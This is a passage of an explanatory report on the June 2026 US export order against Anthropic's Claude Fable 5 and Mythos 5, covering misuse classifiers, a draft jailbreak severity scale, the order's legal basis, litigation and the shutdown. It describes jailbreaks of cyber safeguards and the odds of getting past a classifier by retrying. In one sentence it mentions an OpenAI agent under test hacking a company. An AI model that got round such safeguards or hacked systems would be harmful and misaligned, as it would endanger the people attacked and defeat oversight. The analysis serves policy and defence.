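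| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
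| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same ones. This is a sensible way to define the danger, but it is hard to enforce because a request to examine a file looks much the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could spot. The classifiers also check the model's output, but they still have to estimate whether other models could have found the same flaw.

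Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to be allowed. A jailbreak that only gets a request through this margin is minor, because the user usually obtains something that was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks reported by June 30, including Amazon's, in this category, and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

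Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by then. But according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited by CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request this jailbreak unlocked. It may have been more serious than the one that led to the order, because an agent can carry out many steps of an attack without further prompting.

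Some jailbreaks will probably always exist. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A government that withdrew a model whenever someone found a jailbreak would therefore have to withdraw every model, so it needs a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

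### The new classifier and its false alarms

Moussouris predicted in June that any attempt to block the reported behavior would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards.

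Even a 99% success rate would offer limited protection against someone who could simply try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might notice a long series of blocked requests because it also looks for patterns of misuse afterward. The figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and a variation might succeed more or less often.

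Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't give a rate. Because most users are honest, even a low rate can affect many of them. Suppose a million coding requests arrive in a day, 100 of them from attackers, and the classifier flags 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the others. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author was blocked while using Fable 5 to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

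When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The new classifier may therefore send the user to a model that can do the same work, unless that model's safeguards block the request. The classifier is still useful if it also stops attempts to use abilities that only Fable 5 has. For the finding in Amazon's report, though, the re-test implies that blocking Fable 5 added little security.

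### The draft severity scale

In the same July post, Anthropic published a draft of the common scale it had announced on June 30. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational only), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

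| Axis | What assessors judge | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of an expert's time |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One technique that works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success in one or two tries by someone with little skill in prompting |
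| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Publication, or a technique so obvious that it might as well be public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompter can use, but that lets them do the work of a team of hackers, would score high for gain and low for ease. The gain score falls if the model produces many false leads and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

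Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick remedy, but they cannot lower it. This rule prevents a developer from explaining away a high score, although a developer that scores its own jailbreak can still be lenient on each axis.

A finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Anthropic does not make clear whether assessors may still raise the level after that. The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless tutorial example of a common database attack, rated CJS-0.

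### From Log4Shell to the Amazon report

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the comparison with existing tools. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a severe vulnerability in Log4j, logging software built into many programs.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it. No other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain would have been large and assessors would have gone on to the other axes. A technique that worked only for this vulnerability would have scored zero for breadth. Assessors could still have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

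Someone who gets a model to find Log4Shell today gains no capability, because an ordinary security scanner would also find it. Scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0.

Under the same rule, the finding in the Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, rates CJS-0. The gain is zero because less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. The finding might have scored higher on the other axes, because Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but assessors would not get to those axes.

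The rating therefore depends almost entirely on the re-test. If an independent tester found that Fable 5 did the work much faster or more reliably than Kimi K2.7, the gain might no longer be zero, and the simplicity of the technique would start to count against Anthropic. The same would happen if the technique also worked on harder vulnerabilities that no other model could find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk fields. The scale can reflect that danger only if assessors look beyond the examples in the first report.

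### A scale written by the companies it rates

Anthropic proposed a severity scale on which the finding that led to its best model being taken off the market appears to rate zero. It is drafting the scale with partners including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell AI models and would benefit from a high threshold for government action. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, and recommends moving the work to an organization with wider membership. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities of all kinds. The founding members of that project include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), so some of the same companies would help write that system too.

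However, the central idea does not depend on Anthropic's interests. CNAS published its own proposal four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria. Under it, officials would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people could reproduce it. CNAS also rates the danger as low when the abilities are already available, but unlike Anthropic, it does not end the assessment on that basis alone.

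CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA assess each reported attack by reproducing it, trying variations and running it against other companies' models. This addresses the conflict of interest better than rewriting the axes would, because even a fair scale is of little use if the developer supplies all the measurements. The agencies would still depend on the developer for access to the model and an explanation of its safeguards, and they might have their own reasons to exaggerate a threat or keep quiet about one.

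### A baseline that moves

A rating can also fall while the danger grows, because it is measured against other available models. Suppose a jailbreak of one model in January gets a high score because it lets novices break into a certain kind of hospital server, which no other tool can do for them. By June, three rival models can do the same. A new jailbreak that unlocks this ability in any of the four now scores zero for capability gain, although more people can attack the hospitals than in January.

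Anthropic's approach makes sense for deciding what to do about one jailbreak. In June, blocking the first model would barely slow an attacker who could turn to the other three, and it would take a useful tool away from the hospitals' own security staff. But each of the four developers could make this argument, and none would have a reason to act first. A government has to consider all four models together, so it needs to measure the total danger as well as how much each jailbreak contributes.

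Defenders also improve, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This point applies only to organizations that keep up. A server that nobody has updated since 2021 is as exposed to Log4Shell as it was then, even though the flaw is a minor problem for companies that have updated their software. The Forum's earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

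The administration official who spoke to Axios used a fixed standard, the level Mythos had set. That standard does not loosen as rival models improve, but it can become outdated. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If they did, officials applying the standard would be restricting American models for abilities also found in models that anyone could download.

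### Acting before there is a score

Officials issued the order about a day after they learned of Amazon's finding. No scale existed for rating the severity of a jailbreak, and a proper assessment would have taken longer. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article relaying Politico's reporting, says the government and Anthropic later agreed that the government had no clear tools for assessing such incidents. During the calls before the shutdown, Anthropic had told officials that other models could do the same work, but the officials had no evidence for this beyond the company's statement.

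Under that kind of uncertainty it can be reasonable to stop first and measure afterward. Let *p* be the probability that a jailbreak is serious, *H* the harm a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of keeping the model offline during the assessment. Stopping first is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If a serious jailbreak would do 50 times as much harm as a shutdown, the shutdown is justified when officials think the chance of such a jailbreak is above 2%. A cyberattack on a bank or a power grid may do lasting damage, while a developer can restore a model within hours.

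This argument supports a short pause better than it supports the order Commerce issued. The harm from withholding the model grows each day, and it includes the flaws that defenders fail to repair without it. As evidence comes in, officials should revise their estimate of how likely the jailbreak is to be serious, but the order set no date for a review. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted and who did not need to get around Fable 5's stronger safeguards. Before completing a full assessment, officials could have quickly compared the outputs with those of a few other models. This would not have proved the technique harmless, but it would have shown whether Anthropic's main claim was plausible.

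Anthropic's proposal does not fully solve the timing problem either. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity," but it doesn't set a deadline for that confirmation or say what it will do with the model in the meantime. CNAS also assumes that the assessment comes first, because it would match the response to the assessed risk. The responses range from repairing the flaw or restricting access to verified users up to closing public access.

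### Who has adopted the scale

No government or formal standards body had publicly adopted Anthropic's scale by late November 2026. That month, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum represents developers, so its support is not official adoption.

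According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Assessors grade capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. They measure capability gain against existing tools, so the baseline still shifts as those tools change. The Forum says a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such jailbreaks through their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

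If officials adopt a scale, they will have to decide what action a given score should lead to. The US government has faced this question with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating ordinary software flaws and the basis for Anthropic's proposal. Resilient Cyber reports that federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, even though a score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision process that considers such circumstances. A jailbreak score has a similar gap, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's servers than against one that only answers customers' questions.

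## The legal basis of the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department could restrict the two models only under a power that Congress had given it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions in the June 12 letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act concerns interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

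Both powers apply only to exports and other transfers of items subject to the EAR. To defend the order in court, the government would have had to show that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to the EAR, that API access exported or released them, and that at least one of the two powers supported a worldwide requirement. An opponent could have defeated the ban on API access by showing that access is not an export, but not by showing only that Lutnick had misused one power, because the other might still have supported the order.

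Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies of the letter. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, says Lutnick did not explain the restrictions. Reuters' report, carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick repeated the test in section 744.22(b) without giving facts to show that the models met it.

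### How an is-informed letter works

An exporter normally learns that it needs a license by checking published rules. ECRA also requires the Commerce Department to maintain a process for informing people individually that they need one, and several sections of the EAR, including 744.22(b), provide for such notice. The requirement binds a company as soon as BIS informs it, and BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

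HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a repost of a trade-press report, reports that in the June 12 letter Lutnick cited the EAR's definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer, and added releases to foreign persons inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

BIS does not have to publish such a letter, because the letter binds only the company that receives it. ECRA also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that normally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and explain their decisions. Section 744.22(b) does not require BIS to disclose its evidence either. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but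 not necessarily these letters, S&P Global reported.

BIS had already used is-informed letters to restrict AI chips.

| Letter | What needed a license | How the public learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Nvidia, August 2022 | A100 and H100 chips for China and Russia | Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator | BIS published a general rule on advanced chips in October 2022 |
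| To Nvidia, April 2025 | H20 chips for China | Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator | The government reversed its position in July 2025 without a public document |
| To Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every destination and foreign person | Anthropic's statement and press reports | Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30 |

According to the National Law Review, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge after the April 2025 letter, and Nvidia's filing is the only public record of that letter. A private letter can therefore cost a company as much as a published rule, while its competitors have to guess whether the same reasoning applies to them. In the 2022 case, competitors could read the general rule about six weeks later.

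The chip letters also had a firmer legal basis. Nobody doubted that a chip was an item or that shipping it to China was an export, and BIS limited both letters to particular destinations. The letters support the government's claim that it can act by letter, but not the claim that API access is an export.

### Whether a model is an item

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Weights fit ECRA's definition of technology fairly well. The definition covers information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and a company with the weights can run the model or build a new version of it. BIS took this view in its 2025 rule when it created 4E091.

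Lutnick went further by naming the models themselves. Mayer Brown writes that if the models are the controlled item, this is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, and not only its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before it could have referred to a language model.

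A bigger difficulty is that information counts as technology only if it is needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify any such items for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The EAR also replace ECRA's "necessary" with "required," which covers only the part of the technology peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. That definition fits a special heat treatment for turbine blades better than a model that can help with thousands of unrelated tasks.

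Classifying a model as technology brings foreign users inside the United States within the deemed-export rule, but it requires the government to say what the technology is for. Classifying the model as software would have avoided that requirement, because software is an item in its own right. But a running model resembles object code, which the rule excludes, so the government would have had trouble justifying the ban on those users.

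Anthropic might also have argued that the models fell under the EAR's exclusion for published material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this exclusion offers a "plausible out" because Fable 5 was so widely available. The exclusion applies to software and technology that the public can obtain and freely redistribute. Fable 5's customers could send it questions but could not copy or redistribute it, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations. Anthropic would also have had to claim both that it had published the model and that its customers had never received it.

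### Whether API access is an export

Suppose a developer in Toronto sends a file to Fable 5 and gets back a list of the file's bugs. The weights stay on a server in the United States, and the developer never sees them or the model's code. The order can cover this exchange only if the model or some controlled technology reached the developer.

BIS had rejected that view of cloud services in its three advisory opinions. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that a person who briefly sees an item does not necessarily receive its technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because nothing has been revealed. On that reasoning, the Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an API reply as a release of the model.

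Commerce would probably respond that distillation could gradually give a rival some of what a control on weights is meant to protect. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to laboriously recovering source code from object code. The possibility of recovering source code does not bring object code under the deemed-export rule, and distillation seems no more direct. Commerce's argument could also justify limits on customers who send millions of requests, but it does little to explain why the developer in Toronto needs a license to check one file.

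*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument, which is that some of a model's *outputs* may be technology because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives these outputs. If Fable 5 gave someone abroad instructions for building controlled intrusion software, the exchange could be an export wherever the weights were.

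This argument covers only some answers. Most customers were asking for things like help with a spreadsheet, and the EAR's controls on technology for intrusion software exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. To justify a complete ban, the government would have had to argue that nobody could separate dangerous answers from harmless ones in advance. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought such an argument would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. Such an argument also conflicts with BIS's 2016 position, because an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology.

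The order was easier to defend as applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them worked directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export controls. But a control limited to weights would not have applied to ordinary customers, and he points out that it might have denied model access to the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Treasury's sanctions office has more experience controlling services, and already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce could borrow this approach, because the sanctions rest on a different statute that covers a wider range of transactions. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The journal considers a 2019 executive order on information technology an equally poor fit, because that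 order targeted imports from foreign adversaries. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as stretching laws about transfers to cover mere use.

### Whether section 4817 allows a control on one company's models

Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide requirement than the other power because it is not limited to a list of countries. It is also a basis for rejecting the complaint that Commerce may not impose a control by private letter. Under the section, the department must establish controls on emerging technologies, including interim controls such as informing a person that a license is required.

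However, the department may use this power only for technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational and essential to national security. The section requires the government to identify such technology through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. Officials must also consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

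Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked the department on June 18 whether it had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for an answer by June 26, but no reply has become public. Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the order, which suggests that the department did not follow the process for these two models.

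The government could have pointed to a consultation from November 2018, soon after Congress passed ECRA, when BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence and machine learning. It could argue that the public had already commented on AI and that the letter only applied a settled view to a new product. But asking whether a broad field might contain technologies worth controlling does not identify any of them. If the 2018 notice were enough, Commerce could rely on it for almost any AI product.

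Interim controls would also serve little purpose if each had to wait for a long consultation. A court might accept that the government can act first and complete the process afterward, although the section refers to technology already identified. Even on that reading, Lutnick would have needed to start the process, but he withdrew the requirement 18 days later without publishing a notice.

The members also asked whether other developers' models had the same abilities. Section 4817 permits a letter to one company, but it controls technologies. If other models had the abilities that concerned officials, the officials would need to explain why only Anthropic's models counted as the emerging technology. They might answer that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic's re-test does not refute this, because it covered only the tasks in Amazon's report.

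### Whether section 744.22 reaches every foreign person

Section 744.22 defines military-intelligence users by country. The order covered users who meet that definition, such as a Chinese army intelligence unit, but also others outside it, such as a hospital in Toronto.

The government's best reply is that paragraph (b) also covers diversion, which often happens through countries that are not listed. A Chinese service could open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic could not reliably tell that company from a real Canadian customer. If BIS could restrict only direct sales to the listed countries, such services could easily evade the restriction. The paragraph also applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS would not have needed to put Claude on the control list first.

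The same paragraph, though, lets BIS require a license for "specific" exports, a word that poorly fits an order covering every transfer of two products to anyone outside the United States and to any foreign person within it. The risk also varied greatly between the people covered. Anthropic knew and could vet its foreign employees and many of its large customers. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

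Lutnick's second letter makes the breadth of the first harder to defend. Axios reported that it exempted named organizations after an evaluation of diversion risks, which is how one would expect the government to apply a test based on diversion. The government could say it needed two weeks to assess those organizations, but that better explains a broad order lasting a few days than one in force "until further notice."

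### What a court can review

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the APA, which lets a court set the decision aside if the agency ignored important evidence, failed to give reasons or misread the law. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts actions under the statute from the APA's provisions on judicial review and rulemaking, so a plaintiff could not win simply by showing that officials had misjudged the jailbreak or failed to explain their decision.

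Courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, known as an *ultra vires* claim, but these claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. The D.C. Circuit considered one under ECRA in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), after BIS put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The court held that the company could not bring its claim under the APA and had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The company failed to show this.

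This standard changes which objections to the June order matter most. The claim that API access is an export may be the government's weakest point on the merits, but ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS from treating it as one. A judge could therefore think the department's reading is wrong and still not find a plain violation. The missing identification process under section 4817 looks more like a breach of a clear duty, though the government could fall back on section 744.22, whose country limits the department itself set by regulation.

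Constitutional claims also remain available. A company that loses a valuable product without warning can argue that the government denied it due process, although courts often let officials act first in an emergency if they offer a hearing soon afterward. It can also argue that the government punished it for its views, or cite rulings that treat some software as speech.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that retaliation claims can succeed. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's measures against the company were illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At a July hearing, she had said that the government's position seemed "at odds" with the First Amendment. The ruling concerned different measures under different laws, so it does not establish a retaliatory motive for the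 June order. Anthropic could also point to its public refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in that dispute, while the government had a separate explanation for the June order in Amazon's report.

### Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, challenged the order on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. Lutnick was among the defendants. Legion was an Anthropic customer and had been using Fable 5 to develop its product. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion said the shutdown had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because it could never make up the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable.

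MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. The case number for Legion's suit is 1:26-cv-02225. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government, and its spokesperson responded to the filing by saying the company was "grateful to the administration" for its work on a solution.

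The Canadian developers mattered to the case. The order did not forbid Americans inside the country from using the models, so the government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone. That argument would not have worked for the developers in Canada, who would have needed a license to use Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to tell which users the order covered.

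Legion brought statutory claims under the APA, ECRA and IEEPA. The APA claim faced the most obvious obstacle, because ECRA excludes APA review. The ECRA claim would have had to meet the high standard for *ultra vires* claims. IEEPA was relevant even though Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA, because section 4817 of ECRA bars controls under that section on technology that IEEPA exempts. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" such as books and films from the president's emergency powers, and Legion argued that this protection applied, according to Harvard Law Review. Treasury has read the exemption as covering only material that already exists, so an answer that a model writes on request might not qualify.

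No court ruled on the order's legal basis, because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Federal defendants normally have 60 days to answer a complaint, and no answer from the government has been reported, so its legal position is known mainly from the letters and Kessler's testimony. Legion's lawyers were from Spencer Fane, which has also criticized the June 30 settlement. One of them says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

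If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that the court had nothing left to decide. It had won on that ground in the D.C. Circuit's *U.S. Ordnance v. Department of State*, a 2007 case under the separate law on arms exports. While a company's appeal was pending, the State Department abandoned its policy of denying the company's license applications. The court dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions.

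Legion would have had a stronger argument for continuing the lawsuit, because Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the license requirement. The government could have replied that a new order would rest on new facts and should be challenged in a separate lawsuit. But officials could then impose another order, withdraw it within a few weeks and again avoid a ruling.

### A published control in the 0Y521 category

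Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a group of temporary control-list entries for items that BIS wants to restrict before it settles on a permanent classification. An entry normally expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item elsewhere on the list. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze aerial and satellite images, and required a license for every destination except Canada. A similar entry for Fable 5 would probably not have affected Legion's developers there.

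A published entry would have applied to every developer with a comparable model. Companies could have checked their products against its technical description, and customers would have had some idea of which models might become unavailable. The entry would not have settled whether API access is an export, because listing an item does not change what counts as exporting it.

BIS could not have produced such an entry in a day. Officials would have had to consult other departments and describe the dangerous models precisely enough to cover Mythos but not ordinary coding assistants. But they would not have had to wait for public comments, because ECRA allows BIS to put a rule into effect immediately and hear objections later. BIS issued the 2022 chip controls, which covered far more products, about six weeks after the first letters. It could use a letter as a stopgap in the same way, with an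 expiry date that would force it to publish a rule or let the restriction lapse.

### A rule based on capabilities

BIS could also write a permanent rule that applies to any model with certain capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software and exploiting them without help. Unlike the 2025 rule's compute threshold, a capability test would measure the danger directly. It would also resolve the House members' question about whether officials judge all models by the same standard.

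The rule would take longer to write than a 0Y521 entry, because BIS would need tests that different laboratories could repeat and a procedure for disputed results. Once in place, however, it could work faster than a letter, because a developer that tested its model before release would know whether it needed a license, and officials would not have to wait for a partner to discover a problem. The rule would be slower to cover an ability that nobody had thought to test, and BIS would have to revise it as open models caught up.

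Officials may be reluctant to give up the letters. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. A published standard would reduce that leverage, because a developer that met it could refuse further requests. Kessler also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But section 744.22 is meant to keep items from foreign military intelligence, and using it to make companies join a voluntary program could be challenged.

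### A statute for blocking unsafe releases

Rozenshtein thinks that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar in an essay shortly before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Both developers and their customers have an interest in such protections.

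Such a law could cover every user, American or foreign, and end the argument over whether API access is an export. Requiring officials to give written reasons would expose weak evidence early, and an appeal would let a court examine classified material in private. But the government would also gain much more power over products sold in the United States, and Congress would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

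Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent under test hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter to Lutnick. Congress may take years to agree on such a law. Even the much narrower Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate after passing the House by a wide margin.

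Congress could pass a law that lets officials block a model in an emergency as quickly as they can by letter, but only for a short period, and requires an outside assessment before they extend the order. Requiring the assessment before every order could delay emergency action by weeks. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar limit, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but by June 26 it would have had to present its evidence or let the model return.

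## Who lost access in June 2026 and what users and allies did next

The June 12 order required a license only for foreign persons and for destinations abroad. Americans in the United States did not need one to use Claude Fable 5, but they lost access on the same evening as customers abroad. CADE's digital-policy note *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

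### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic said in its June 30 post that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have blocked foreign network addresses fairly quickly, but that would have missed foreign persons living in the United States, and people abroad could have evaded the block with a virtual private network. If, for example, a million people in the country used Fable 5 and 3% of them were foreign persons, such as students on visas, Anthropic would have needed licenses for 30,000 users. If it had asked everyone to declare their status and 95% of the foreign persons had answered honestly, 1,500 would still have had unlicensed access.

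The penalties made such errors hard to accept. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, but willfully violating an export order is a crime under ECRA, as the US Department of Justice explains in a court filing, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that checked carefully and missed a few users would probably not have acted willfully, but one that read the letter and kept serving millions of people it could not identify would have had a weaker defense.

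Applying for licenses would not have kept the models online either. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as demanding an "individually-validated license," which BIS grants for a particular transaction after reviewing the parties to it. BIS and the other reviewing departments can take up to 90 days to review an application. The law firm Steptoe notes that Anthropic would have needed licenses covering every affected foreign national.

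Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, which only a small number of known organizations used. Anthropic could have asked each of them to limit the model to American staff in the United States, and some could probably have done so within a few days. Instead, it kept Mythos 5 off for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted a list of users. Reddie says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A complete outage gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. But Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading of the order could also cover foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure, so even a service limited to Americans might have required changes inside Anthropic.

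Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government, blamed the order alone. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. Legion needed this argument because a plaintiff suing the government has to show that the government caused its loss.

### How the shutdown reached each platform

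Anthropic could end access directly on its own products: the Claude.ai chatbot, the Claude Code and Claude Cowork tools, and the Claude Platform, where developers use its API. It needed other companies' help to end access on their platforms.

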